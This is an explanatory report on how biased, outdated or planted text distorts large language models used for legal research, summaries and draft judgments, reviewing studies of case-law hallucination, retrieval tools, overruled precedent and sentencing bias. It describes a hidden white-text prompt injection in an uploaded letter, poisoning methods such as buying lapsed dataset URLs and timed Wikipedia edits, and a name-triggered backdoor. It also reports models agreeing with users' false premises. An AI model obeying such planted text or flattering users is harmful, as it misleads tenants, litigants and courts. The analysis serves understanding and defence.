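# Training-data bias and contamination in large language models used for legal analysis

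## How faulty or planted text reaches a model's legal answer

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Lawyers use such models to find law, summarise court filings and draft documents. Judges use them too. In a December 2025 survey of a random sample of US federal judges, more than 60% of the 112 who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). Legal research was the most common use, at 30%. Only 1.8% had used AI to draft orders, opinions or other filed documents, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). The margin of error is about nine percentage points, and fewer than a quarter of the judges approached took part.

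A model's answer depends on the text it was trained on and the text it receives when someone asks a question. Either can be slanted, out of date, false or planted.

### From training text to a legal answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a model. They first collect and clean text from across the internet. In general training, or pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections whenever it makes a mistake. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples and rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer. The text used across these stages is the model's training data. The finished model keeps statistical traces of this text and does not look it up when it answers.

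The first stage, general training, uses a good deal of legal text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an open collection for this stage, contains 6.7 million American court cases, along with regulatory documents from US federal agencies.

Legal products usually add a search step. In retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, the system searches a collection of statutes, decisions or web pages and gives the model what it finds along with the question. A user who wants a summary uploads the filing. For a draft decision, a court might supply both parties' filings and an instruction about the form of the judgment. In each case the model receives one long stretch of text and continues it.

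A statute is a law passed by a legislature. A precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts follow, often because they must. Its holding is the ruling on the point of law that decided the case, as opposed to other remarks the judges made along the way. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) defines overruling in US law as a later court declaring that an earlier decision should no longer be followed as binding precedent. An overruled decision stays in the law reports with its wording unchanged, so a reader or a model needs the later decision to discover that the earlier one has lost its force.

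Courts also have a duty to give each party a fair chance to present its case and answer the other's. A summary that leaves out the tenant's reply can undermine that duty even if every sentence in it is true.

### One question, four points of entry

In an invented case, a tenant rents a furnished flat in California from a company that owns a dozen apartment buildings. The tenancy begins in September 2025, with rent of $2,000 a month and a $6,000 deposit. The tenant moves out and leaves the flat as clean as it was at the start, but the company keeps the whole deposit, citing faded paint and the cost of professional cleaners. Is the company allowed to do this?

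It may not. A landlord can charge for cleaning only to return the home to its original state, and for damage only beyond normal wear and tear, according to California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*. The deposit was also too large from the start. Since July 1, 2024, most landlords may take only one month's rent, whether or not the home is furnished, according to Berkeley Rent Board's *Security Deposits*. Before that date, the limit was two months for an unfurnished home and three for a furnished one. Some small landlords may still take two months' rent, but not from a service member, according to the text of Assembly Bill 12 in LegiScan's *Bill Text*. That exception doesn't cover a company with a dozen buildings, so the company should never have held more than $2,000.

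**General training.** For years, leaflets and websites gave three months' rent as the limit for furnished homes. Much of that text, accurate when written, is still online or in old copies of the web. A model trained on many such pages and few newer ones could answer that the $6,000 deposit was lawful. It could also miss the rule, in force since April 2025, that landlords must photograph the home before any repair or cleaning they intend to charge for.

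The choice of fine-tuning documents can bias a model's legal answers even if each document is accurate about its own case. Suppose a vendor builds an assistant for property managers and fine-tunes it on several thousand letters by landlords' lawyers, most of them defending deductions from security deposits. The model might then answer that the company may deduct "reasonable" painting and cleaning costs, without mentioning wear and tear.

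**The search collection.** A web page can be wrong today about a law that changed two years ago. Civic Letters' *California security deposit law*, last updated in April 2026, gives two months' rent as the limit for furnished homes, which the Berkeley Rent Board's account contradicts. If a retrieval system found that page, the model could tell the tenant that the company took $2,000 too much, when the true figure is $4,000. The model would have reported its source faithfully. Retrieval supplies newer text than training does, but it offers little protection when the newer text is wrong. (There is no evidence that any model has relied on this particular page.)

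Planted text can reach a model through a document the user supplies. Suppose a tenant is disputing a company's deductions and uploads the company's reply letter for a summary. Someone has hidden an instruction at the foot of the letter, in white type on a white background, to report that the tenant accepted all the deductions. The model may obey it and tell the tenant that the dispute is over. Text that a model may obey as an instruction when it should only analyse it is called prompt injection. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, attributes the weakness to models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. Hidden instructions of this kind have been found in court filings in Brazil and Connecticut.

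### Slant, error and manipulation

The examples above involve different kinds of trouble, and the remedies differ too.

Training-data bias is a systematic slant in the training data that carries over into a model's answers. The landlord letters are a small example. Over-represented courts or a record of past discrimination can have the same effect on a larger scale. Uneven coverage is easy to find in open datasets. The legal part of *Common Corpus* (2025), another collection for general training, has about five times as much text from two American case-law sources as from its European Union open-data source. A researcher would have to test whether this imbalance leads a model to give American answers to European questions.

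Contamination is the presence of false, outdated or hostile text in what a model learns from or reads. The old three-month limit and the mistaken web page both count. Checking facts and dates can remove such text, whereas a collection of perfectly accurate letters may still be slanted. (Machine-learning researchers also use "contamination" for test questions that end up in training data, a separate problem that goes by the name of test leakage here.)

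Data poisoning means deliberately planting text in training data or in a search collection to change a model's answers. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for attacks on training and fine-tuning. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) extends it to search databases and to the examples that users put in their questions. The wider sense suits legal work because much of the text that matters arrives after training.

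A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, an attacker might add fine-tuning examples in which one property company's name always goes with an answer in the landlord's favour. The model would still advise other landlords' tenants correctly, so a test that never used the company's name would miss the problem. An attacker could also, in principle, poison a model by deleting text. Removing the pages about Assembly Bill 12 would leave nothing in the training data to contradict the old limit. Fendley and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied this kind of poisoning.

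He et al. are sceptical about how practical these attacks are, because much of the research assumes access to data that outsiders seldom have. Developers clean web text before training on it and usually keep later training sets private, and later stages of training can dilute text planted in an earlier one. But web data is still vulnerable, partly because some dataset publishers distribute lists of web addresses instead of the text itself. NIST describes how an attacker can buy lapsed addresses on such a list and put new content there. He et al. also cite work on editing Wikipedia just before a dataset builder copies it.

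Their scepticism is less convincing for documents that users supply. A party to a lawsuit can get text to a court's model without breaking into any system, because it has a right to file documents and the court has a duty to consider them.

### False answers and unlawful ones

An output is false if it misstates the law or the facts, and unlawful if acting on it would break a legal rule. The two problems often overlap, but either can occur alone.

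Suppose the model correctly advises the company, a landlord, to return the deposit but cites a court decision that does not exist. The company breaks no rule by following the advice. The invented decision is still a standard example of hallucination, a confident statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its source.

Suppose another tenant leaves early after suffering violence at home and gives the written notice that California law provides for. The landlord asks a model for a letter deducting the rent for the rest of the lease from the deposit. The model gets the names, dates and sums right, but a landlord who sends that letter and keeps the money breaks the law. In these circumstances, the landlord cannot use the deposit as a penalty for leaving early or to cover rent after the tenancy ended. If a judge finds bad faith, the tenant may recover the deposit plus up to twice its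 amount in damages, according to the California Courts' guide.

A draft judgment that awards a tenant less because of her nationality could likewise contain no factual errors, so checking its citations would not expose the bias.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

Models sometimes repeat errors from their training text, but several other causes can produce the same wrong answer, so a wrong answer alone does not show that the data was bad.

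One is the training objective. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that a model can be expected to make errors after general training even if its training text contains none. They compare producing statements with the easier job of sorting them into valid and erroneous. To turn a model into a sorter, they count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold, and test this on an even mix of valid statements and errors. The result is a lower limit:

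error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of plausible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text at that threshold, and ordinary pre-training tends to keep it small. The middle term is also small when a question has one right answer and many plausible wrong ones. When both terms are small, a model that cannot tell true from false statements of some kind will also produce false ones.

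"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as its main example because no pattern lets anyone work out a stranger's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has had only general training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The volume and page number of a little-cited court decision seem to be the same sort of fact, although the paper's proof does not deal with law specifically. The proof also does not show that a finished product must hallucinate, since the product could answer "I don't know".

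Most of the prominent tests that Kalai and colleagues examined discourage models from admitting ignorance. They give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can raise the score but not lower it. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error, where t is a stated confidence level. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

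The wording of a request also affects the answer. Training that rewards answers people like can teach a model to accommodate the user. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews this as one of the explanations of hallucination. Whatever the statute provides, a landlord who asks "why am I entitled to keep this deposit?" may get reasons for keeping it, and a tenant who objects to the model's answer may get a retraction.

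Weak reasoning can also cause errors. Zhang and colleagues gave models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that expressly overruled earlier cases, and asked them to name the overruled cases. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, failed to name them all in more than a quarter of the tests. The correct information was in the input, so missing or false text cannot fully explain the failures. The models did worse on older opinions, which the researchers attribute to training data dominated by modern legal writing. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the answers and did not examine the training data.

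LawNext reports an anecdote from the survey of federal judges in which a judge's law clerk asked an AI tool for a memo, and 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake. Bad training text could have caused this, but so could guesswork by the model, even if nothing was wrong with its training data.

When training data are open, researchers can search them for text that matches a model's answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that finds word-for-word matches between an open OLMo model's answer and its training data, which for the largest model covered is about 3.2 billion documents. For the tenant's question, it might turn up an old leaflet with the three-month limit. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that matching also does not explain how a model combined several sources.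 Researchers can get stronger evidence by deliberately changing the training data and comparing the resulting models, a use of poisoning techniques that He and colleagues recommend.

Outsiders can rarely do either with a commercial model, because developers disclose little about what they trained it on. Search results and uploaded documents are easier to investigate. A lawyer who suspects the company's letter can remove it and ask the question again, preferably several times, since models can give different answers to the same question. If the tenant's supposed consent appears in the answers only when the letter is included, the letter is very probably the source. No such quick test exists for a sentence the model learned during training.

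## What models get wrong about American case law

Outsiders who cannot inspect a model's training data can still ask it about thousands of court decisions and see where its errors fall. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) used this method on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, all widely used at the time. On direct questions about randomly chosen federal cases, GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these rates are out of date. The pattern of errors is of more lasting interest because it may reflect what the training text covered well and badly.

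### Fourteen questions about real cases

Most federal cases begin in one of 94 district courts. Appeals go to one of 13 courts of appeals, most of which cover a region called a circuit, and the Supreme Court takes a small number of cases from there. Dahl and colleagues drew 5,000 published decisions from each level, spread across years and places, and sent the models more than 800,000 queries.

The 14 kinds of question fell into three grades of difficulty. The easy ones asked whether a case existed, which court decided it, who wrote the majority opinion and what its citation was. The middle grade required some knowledge of the opinion, such as whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision below or which earlier cases it cited. The hardest questions asked for the facts, the legal issue or the central holding, or whether two cases agreed.

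For nine of the 14 kinds of question, existing databases held the right answers, and the error rate was the share of answers that did not match. The researchers set each model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero for these questions so that it gave its most probable answer. The other five kinds had no answer key, so they raised the temperature, asked each question twice and used GPT-4 to check the two replies for contradictions. If two replies contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. This test misses errors that a model repeats, so the resulting rates are minimums.

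GPT-4's error rates on four of the questions varied a good deal with the level of the court:

| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| What is the citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| What is the central holding? (minimum, 100 cases per level) | 60% | 83% | 77% |

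Averaged over models and tasks, errors were rarest for the Supreme Court and most common for the district courts. The first row exaggerates this trend because the citation in the question reveals the level of the court, which leaves one possible answer for a Supreme Court case, 13 for an appeal and 94 for a district court case. The citation row shows the opposite trend.

Most of the four models scored well at confirming that a case existed, partly because they tended to answer yes for any case, including invented ones. All four did about as well as chance at judging whether two Supreme Court cases agreed.

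Dahl and colleagues ranked Supreme Court decisions by prominence, measured by their place in the network of citations between decisions, and found that errors fell sharply above roughly the 90th percentile for every model except Llama 2. The models did worst on the Court's oldest and newest decisions and best on those from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was chief justice. Among the courts of appeals, they did best on the circuits that include California, New York, Pennsylvania and Maine, and generally worse on those in the middle of the country. The regional differences were modest, with average error rates from roughly 68% to 76%.

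The models' confidence was a poor guide to these errors. The researchers measured confidence by sampling ten answers to a question and counting how many agreed with the model's main answer. All four models were overconfident. GPT-4, the most accurate, had an average gap of 19 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, compared with about six for PaLM 2.

### What uneven coverage can explain

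Later judges, textbook writers and journalists discuss a famous decision many times, while a routine district court ruling may appear in the training text only once, as the opinion itself. The proof about birthdays described earlier gives a reason to expect errors on facts that appear only once, even if every document is accurate. Uneven coverage would also explain the effect of a case's age, since few people still write about most decisions from the 1820s and there has been little time to write about last year's.

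This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference from the models' answers. Dahl and colleagues knew that developers train models on American case law, most of which is in the public domain, but they did not count how often each case appeared in the training data. They measured a case's fame by how often other courts cited it, which is only a stand-in for how often it appeared in that data. The explanation also fits poorly with the fact that the models did worst on cases from the court of appeals for the District of Columbia, which lawyers generally regard as the most influential of the 13 federal appeals courts.

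The models also credited too many opinions to a few justices. Llama 2 disproportionately named Joseph Story, who wrote the 1841 *Amistad* opinion. The training text may mention Story more often than his colleagues, but perfectly proportionate data can also produce this kind of error. Suppose one justice wrote 20% of a period's opinions, more than any colleague. A model that recognised the period but not the case would be right most often if it named that justice. At temperature zero it would do so every time, crediting the justice with five times the true share. PaLM 2 over-credited John McLean, who is better known for his dissents. All four models probably learned from much the same court opinions, so the differences in which justices they over-credited suggest that something besides the coverage of case law was involved.

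In a further experiment, the researchers asked questions with false premises, either about a dissent by a judge who had not dissented or about the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a decision it had never overruled. GPT-4 accepted 69% of the false dissents in Supreme Court cases and 53% of the false overrulings. PaLM 2 accepted nearly all of both. Llama 2 accepted almost none, but often because it answered that the case or the judge did not exist.

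Training-data coverage may also contribute. Legal writers usually mention an overruling because one happened, and they rarely record that a judge did not dissent. The training data therefore contains many examples of a year following the word "overruled" and few of anyone correcting a question's false premise. Dahl and colleagues treat the behaviour as a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. This tendency may come more from the later stages of training than from the case law in the training data, but their experiment cannot separate the two causes.

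The risk is probably greatest for people without lawyers. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that they often describe their problems in everyday terms or through popular misconceptions about the law, and argues that a model may then base its whole answer on the misconception. This is a reasoned guess, as the paper did not measure how such people fare.

### Research tools that search first

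Legal publishers offered retrieval as the solution, since a model that can look up an obscure decision does not have to guess its details. In early 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval cut hallucinations in the company's Westlaw research tool to "nearly zero".

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested that claim on three products: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the study, so that nobody could accuse them of picking the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 concerned recent changes in the law or differences between jurisdictions, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts about cases.

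The researchers scored the answers by hand. They called an answer hallucinated if it made a false claim or cited a source that did not support its claim. They counted refusals as incomplete, along with correct answers that lacked citations for their key points. A fourth scorer, working only from the written rules, agreed with the original verdict on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

In tests run from March to May 2024, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on one in three. Later papers often quote these rates as 17% to 33%. The products were already changing during the tests. The questions were also deliberately difficult, so even for that period the rates do not estimate how often an ordinary query went wrong.

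All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a search step, so retrieval helped, but some of the improvement came from answering fewer questions fully. Ask Practical Law AI, which searched only a library of practice articles, gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions and fully accurate ones to 19%. When it or Westlaw's tool gave a direct answer, that answer was not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Lexis+ AI did better, with 65% of its answers accurate and 18% incomplete.

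Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 itself handled false premises better than expected, often correcting the mistake. One question asked for a case showing that a careless act by the government can violate the right to due process, and Lexis+ AI replied that only intentional acts can. This test used different questions from those of Dahl and colleagues and a GPT-4 version a few months newer, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a model's training data on case law does not inevitably lead it to accept false premises.

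### Why the search step did not end the errors

Each tool listed the documents it had retrieved, which allowed Magesh and colleagues to compare them with the answer and look for the likely cause of an error. They could not see which passages had reached the model, so their diagnoses remain partly guesswork. Many errors had more than one cause, and the columns therefore add up to more than 100%:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
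|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Authority that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Poor retrieval often came from treating similar words as similar law. Search systems typically look for passages that resemble the question. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact by people accused of crimes, Lexis+ AI relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Finding the right source can also require some legal analysis first. When asked whether a court should dismiss a claim over a fatal plane crash, where the real issue was negligence, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved articles on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

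Other errors occurred even when the tool had found a suitable document. A court opinion describes the parties' arguments and the lower court's view before giving the court's own, so a summary can easily credit the court with a position it rejected. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the Court held. It also reported that a federal appeals court had found a law unconstitutional when the court had rejected that argument. In another answer, it described the Nebraska Supreme Court as reversing the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which a state court cannot do.

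A link to a real case does little to ensure that a model's answer about it is correct. In one test, Lexis+ AI was asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and it offered a real decision by a different judge. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and this citation met that description only in the narrow sense that its link led to a real document.

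*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether the cited authority supports the particular claim, given the jurisdiction, the date, the stage of the proceedings and the standing of the source. A dissent or an agency's FAQ may be genuine and still be the wrong support for a statement of binding law. This test is much better suited to the errors above than checking that the case exists, but it takes far more work to apply.

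### Overruled law by two routes

Abortion law shows how hard it can be to find the source of an outdated answer. In 1992, in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the Supreme Court held that states could not place an "undue burden" on abortion before a fetus is viable. The Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Two years later, both Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI still presented the undue burden standard as current law, apparently for different reasons.

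Lexis+ AI cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that no court had overturned, and relied on its description of *Casey*, so the outdated rule was in the retrieved text. This is the same kind of contamination as in the example of the old web page on security deposits, except that the source was a court opinion that no check for fake or overruled cases would have removed. Ask Practical Law AI cited three articles that all discussed the reversal, one of which mentioned the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, the earlier abortion precedent, in its title. Its sources were up to date, so the error must have arisen later, perhaps because the model had learned from decades of text applying *Casey*. Magesh and colleagues note that a model may follow the bulk of its training data over the retrieved documents, though nobody has shown that this happened here.

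Lexis+ AI also described a California rule on searching cars as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. It made a similar error with a Missouri ban on sleeping on state land, citing the case in which the state's supreme court had struck down the ban.

Publishers flag decisions that later courts have rejected, and an obvious remedy is to filter results using these flags. Errors in Westlaw's tool suggest that the filtering has to happen before the tool writes its answer. The tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without any citation. The researchers suspect that it wrote the sentence first and then suppressed citations to flagged cases. If so, the filter left the error in the answer but removed the citation that could have alerted readers to it.

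In the study of overruled precedents by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, the models received the full opinions, so retrieval played no part. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro named every overruled decision in 73% of the 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases and GPT-5 did so in 71%, while three smaller or cheaper models ranged from 1% to 33%. The median opinion was about 17,600 words long. Some answers left out one of several overruled cases, some named a case that the opinion only discussed, and a few named a case that the opinion did not mention.

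A breakdown by period only partly supports the researchers' view that modern training text explains the weaker results on old opinions. GPT-5's success rate fell from 82% for opinions since 1954 to 54% for those of 1882 to 1953, and to 35% for earlier ones. Gemini's fell much less, from 75% to 72% and then 65%. The earliest group contains only 17 pairs, of which GPT-5 got six right and Gemini 11. Google may have trained Gemini on more old law, or Gemini may be better at reading unfamiliar prose, but the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

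The task was still hard when the researchers named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier. GPT-5 wrongly answered no in 55 of the 236 cases. Gemini answered "unknown" in 131, which is less helpful but also less dangerous to a lawyer. Both models had perfect scores when the researchers reversed the question and asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one. The dates alone are enough to answer that, so the result shows little about whether the models understood the opinion.

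### Wrong statutes and stray opinions in the input

The studies discussed so far start with an error and work back to a possible cause. *J&H* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead added misleading text to questions about criminal cases and measured how much accuracy fell. Its material was Chinese, but its method gives firmer evidence about cause than any of the American studies, because the two versions of each question differed only in the inserted or altered text.

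Each question described the facts of a case and offered four possible crimes, one correct and three that lawyers might confuse with it. The cases came from two collections, one of 15,806 and one of 3,323. The researchers based their changes on mistakes from real legal work, such as typing errors, legal synonyms and retrieving the wrong statute, and designed the changes so that a competent lawyer would still reach the same answer.

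Some changes concerned the law, inserting the statute for one of the wrong crimes with a note that the model could refer to it. Others altered the description of the facts, for example by replacing words with everyday or legal synonyms, or by adding that it was "a dark night, a perfect time for murder". A third group added a sentence saying that a schoolchild, a law student or a judge thought the defendant had committed one of the wrong crimes, or that the defendant had committed that crime in the past, which under Chinese law has no bearing on the current charge.

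None of the five models proved robust. They were GPT-3.5, three openly released models and Farui, a Chinese model specialised in law. Sentences that suggested a conclusion did particular damage, while misleading text in the middle of the input had the least effect. The finding matters for summaries and draft judgments, since court files are full of other people's conclusions. (An opponent could also plant such text on purpose.)

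Hu and colleagues compared three remedies that leave the model unchanged: retrieval, chain-of-thought prompting (in which the model writes out its reasoning step by step), and a few worked examples in the prompt. Each helped somewhat, but none solved the problem. A retrieval system that fetched the wrong statute would also recreate one of the original faults. The researchers conclude that improvement has to come from training. However, the models they tested are now several generations old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

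### Tests of newer models

Invented citations have become much rarer since the first version of ChatGPT, though the decline has not been steady. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. It counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The rate fell from around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

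Poor coverage of obscure cases cannot fully explain the rise, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and had the lowest error rates. The newer models also put more citations in each document, so a reader has more to check even at the same error rate. The count leaves out real cases that do not support the point they are cited for, which were a large part of the problem with the retrieval tools.

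Recalling the right authority from memory is much harder. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) used questions built from 1,000 recent American opinions to test whether 21 models, without search, could name the authorities the court had cited. The best, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. A model earns no credit for a real and relevant precedent that the court did not cite, so a low score does not mean that the model invented its cases.

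*LegalCiteBench* tested 21 models, and SaulLM-54B, which had extra training on legal text, was the best at spotting errors in citations, with a score of 76. It scored only 3.8 on recalling authorities. The extra legal text evidently improved some skills without giving the model a reliable memory for volume and page numbers. Size did not help recall much either, as the score for Llama 3.1 rose only from 1.5 to 3.8 in a version with nearly nine times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

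Instructing models not to guess had mixed results. Chen and colleagues told three open models to say so if they were unsure of a citation. Among the smaller Llama model's low-scoring answers, the share that named a specific authority fell from 100% to 63%. That share barely changed for a Mistral model. The instruction prevented some false answers, but all three models still gave almost no correct ones.

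Models also tend to choose a holding for a cited case when none of the options is right. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, used 5,314 passages from US opinions, each with five possible holdings for a cited case. Demir replaced the correct holding in 1,670 of them with one from another case, and added the option "none of these" to every question. Six conventional models still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the altered questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate and GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, the highest, but Claude Haiku 5.5, a 2026 model, still reached 81%.

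All six were small or inexpensive models on their lowest reasoning settings, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems of 2026. Demir attributes the errors to the rewards for guessing that Kalai and colleagues described, and the results do not suggest that bad data caused them.

Models have made progress in recalling case law. Given only a case's citation and five possible holdings, the strongest models in Demir's study picked the right holding about three times in four, compared with one in five by chance. That is a good deal of recall, although choosing from a list is easier than stating a holding unaided.

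Models can still give wrong answers when supplied with the right text. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, warn that retrieval systems can add inferences their sources do not support. They also cite a 2025 test in which models given the rules of the standard American citation guide followed them correctly only 77% of the time. Demir reports that in October 2026 a federal court was dealing with filings whose author admitted to copying legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Such a case shows that the problem persists, but neither it nor the 2024 error rates can show how common the problem is now.

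A second model can catch some of the remaining errors. Demir paired Gemini 3.8 Flash with an inexpensive "decision model", which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, and accepted an answer only when the two agreed. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of all questions to 9.4%, but the share of questions sent to a person even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3% to 12.7%. That seems a good trade-off for most legal work, since looking up a case takes minutes and a false citation can lead to sanctions.

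Checking a finished document is harder, because the checker has to find the sources itself. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson inserted errors into excerpts from real appeal briefs and gave GPT-5 access to legal search tools. It caught 84% of the faulty citations, but its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was 55%, which implies that more than half of its warnings were mistaken. It did worst on wrong page references, catching 53% of them. Some of these failures occurred because the page numbers and decisions it needed were not freely available online. People without a subscription to a commercial legal database have the same problem when they check a model's citations.

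## Verdicts that change with who the parties are

A counterfactual audit changes one detail of a case, such as a party's sex, and checks whether the model's answer changes. Because the rest of the file stays the same, only the changed detail or chance can explain a difference. Checking the citations in a draft judgment, by contrast, will not show whether a defendant received a longer sentence because she is a woman. Reading the reasons may not show it either, since any single sentence could have a lawful explanation.

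In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran such an audit on 16 models, which they told to act as judges and sentence defendants in Chinese criminal cases.

### One changed sentence in a real case

The facts came from LEEC, a collection of 15,919 Chinese court documents. Legal experts had marked details about the defendant and the trial, along with the sentence that revealed each detail. Hu and colleagues drew 1,100 documents and replaced such sentences with alternatives, for example changing "Defendant is male" to "Defendant is female". They call each detail a label and each alternative a value. Their 65 labels have a total of 161 values, which gives 177,100 versions of the facts (1,100 × 161).

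Twenty-five labels concern the crime and the people involved, such as the defendant's ethnicity, the victim's religion or the season. The other 40 concern the procedure, including the judge's age, the level of the court and whether the court broadcast the trial online. Most of the labels did not come from LEEC. The team added details that Chinese judgments rarely record, such as the parties' sexual orientation.

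Each version went to the model in a separate query, so the model could not compare them. It had to return the crime, the verdict, the type of punishment and its length in months. The prompt gave the new sentence priority over anything in the file that contradicted it. This keeps contradictions from muddling the test, but it may also make a detail look more important than it would in an ordinary case file.

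### Three measures of unequal treatment

In an invented example, a model sentences four burglars, first as men and then as women:

| Case | Real sentence (months) | Model's sentence for a man | Model's sentence for a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 24 | 24 | 30 |
| C | 36 | 36 | 45 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 60 |

**Inconsistency** is the share of cases in which the answer changes when the label's value changes. Here it is two out of four, or 50%. For several labels together, the researchers take a weighted average:

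inconsistency = Σ(w × p) ÷ Σw

For each label, p is the share of cases that changed and w is the number of usable cases. Suppose the model also changed one of 12 sentences when the crime moved from morning to afternoon. Its overall inconsistency would be (4 × 1/2 + 12 × 1/12) ÷ 16, or about 19%.

A model that favours men in half the cases and women in the other half is inconsistent but not necessarily prejudiced. **Bias**, as Hu and colleagues define it, is a systematic shift in one direction. They estimate it with a regression, shown here for a label with two values:

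ln(sentence + 1) = γ + α × T + β(case) + ε

T is 1 for the changed version and 0 for the original. β(case) covers everything specific to a case, such as the gravity of the crime. γ is a constant, and ε is the unexplained remainder. α is the effect of the changed detail, and because of the logarithm, it can be read as an approximate percentage change. In the example, α is 0.108, so the women's sentences are about 11% longer. Four cases are too few to rule out chance, but the real regressions used about a thousand documents each.

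Testing many details creates another problem, because some will look significant by luck. With 96 tests and a threshold of 10%, chance alone should produce nine or ten false alarms. The researchers therefore calculated how likely a model was to produce at least k significant results if it had no bias at all:

P(at least k) = Σ C(N, j) × τ^j × (1 − τ)^(N − j), summed from j = k to j = N

N is the number of tests, τ is the threshold and C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j tests out of N. The formula treats the tests as independent, so if a model reacts to several related details in the same way, the result will look somewhat more certain than it is.

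**Imbalanced inaccuracy** asks whether the model's errors are larger for one group. The regression is the same, except that the left side becomes the distance between the model's sentence and the real one:

|model's sentence − real sentence| = γ + α × T + β(case) + ε

In the example, the average error is zero for men and 3.75 months for women. A model can be biased even if it is equally accurate for both sexes. If the human judges had given 27 months in case B and 40.5 in case C, the model would have been equally far off for men and women, but its bias against women would not have changed. The measure also treats the human judge's sentence as correct, although the judge may have been biased too.

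### What moved the sentences

Fifteen of the models took the main test at temperature zero. Their inconsistency ranged from 7.5% for GLM-4 Flash to 59% for LFM 40B, with a median of 17%. All but LFM 40B showed more bias than chance could plausibly explain. LFM 40B had 12 significant results, while Phi-4 had the most, with 39. Fourteen models also showed imbalanced inaccuracy.

Demographic labels such as ethnicity and religion produced clearly more bias than other labels. Procedural labels produced slightly more bias than labels about the crime, mainly because of the judge's characteristics. However, two of the most influential labels were not demographic. Most models gave longer sentences when a higher court heard the case or when the authorities had restricted the defendant's liberty before trial. The defendant's wealth also mattered in most models, which usually favored defendants with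 no savings.

Most of the individual effects were a few percent. One of the largest and strangest was in LFM 7B, which gave sentences about 40% shorter when the judge had no savings than when the judge had a million yuan.

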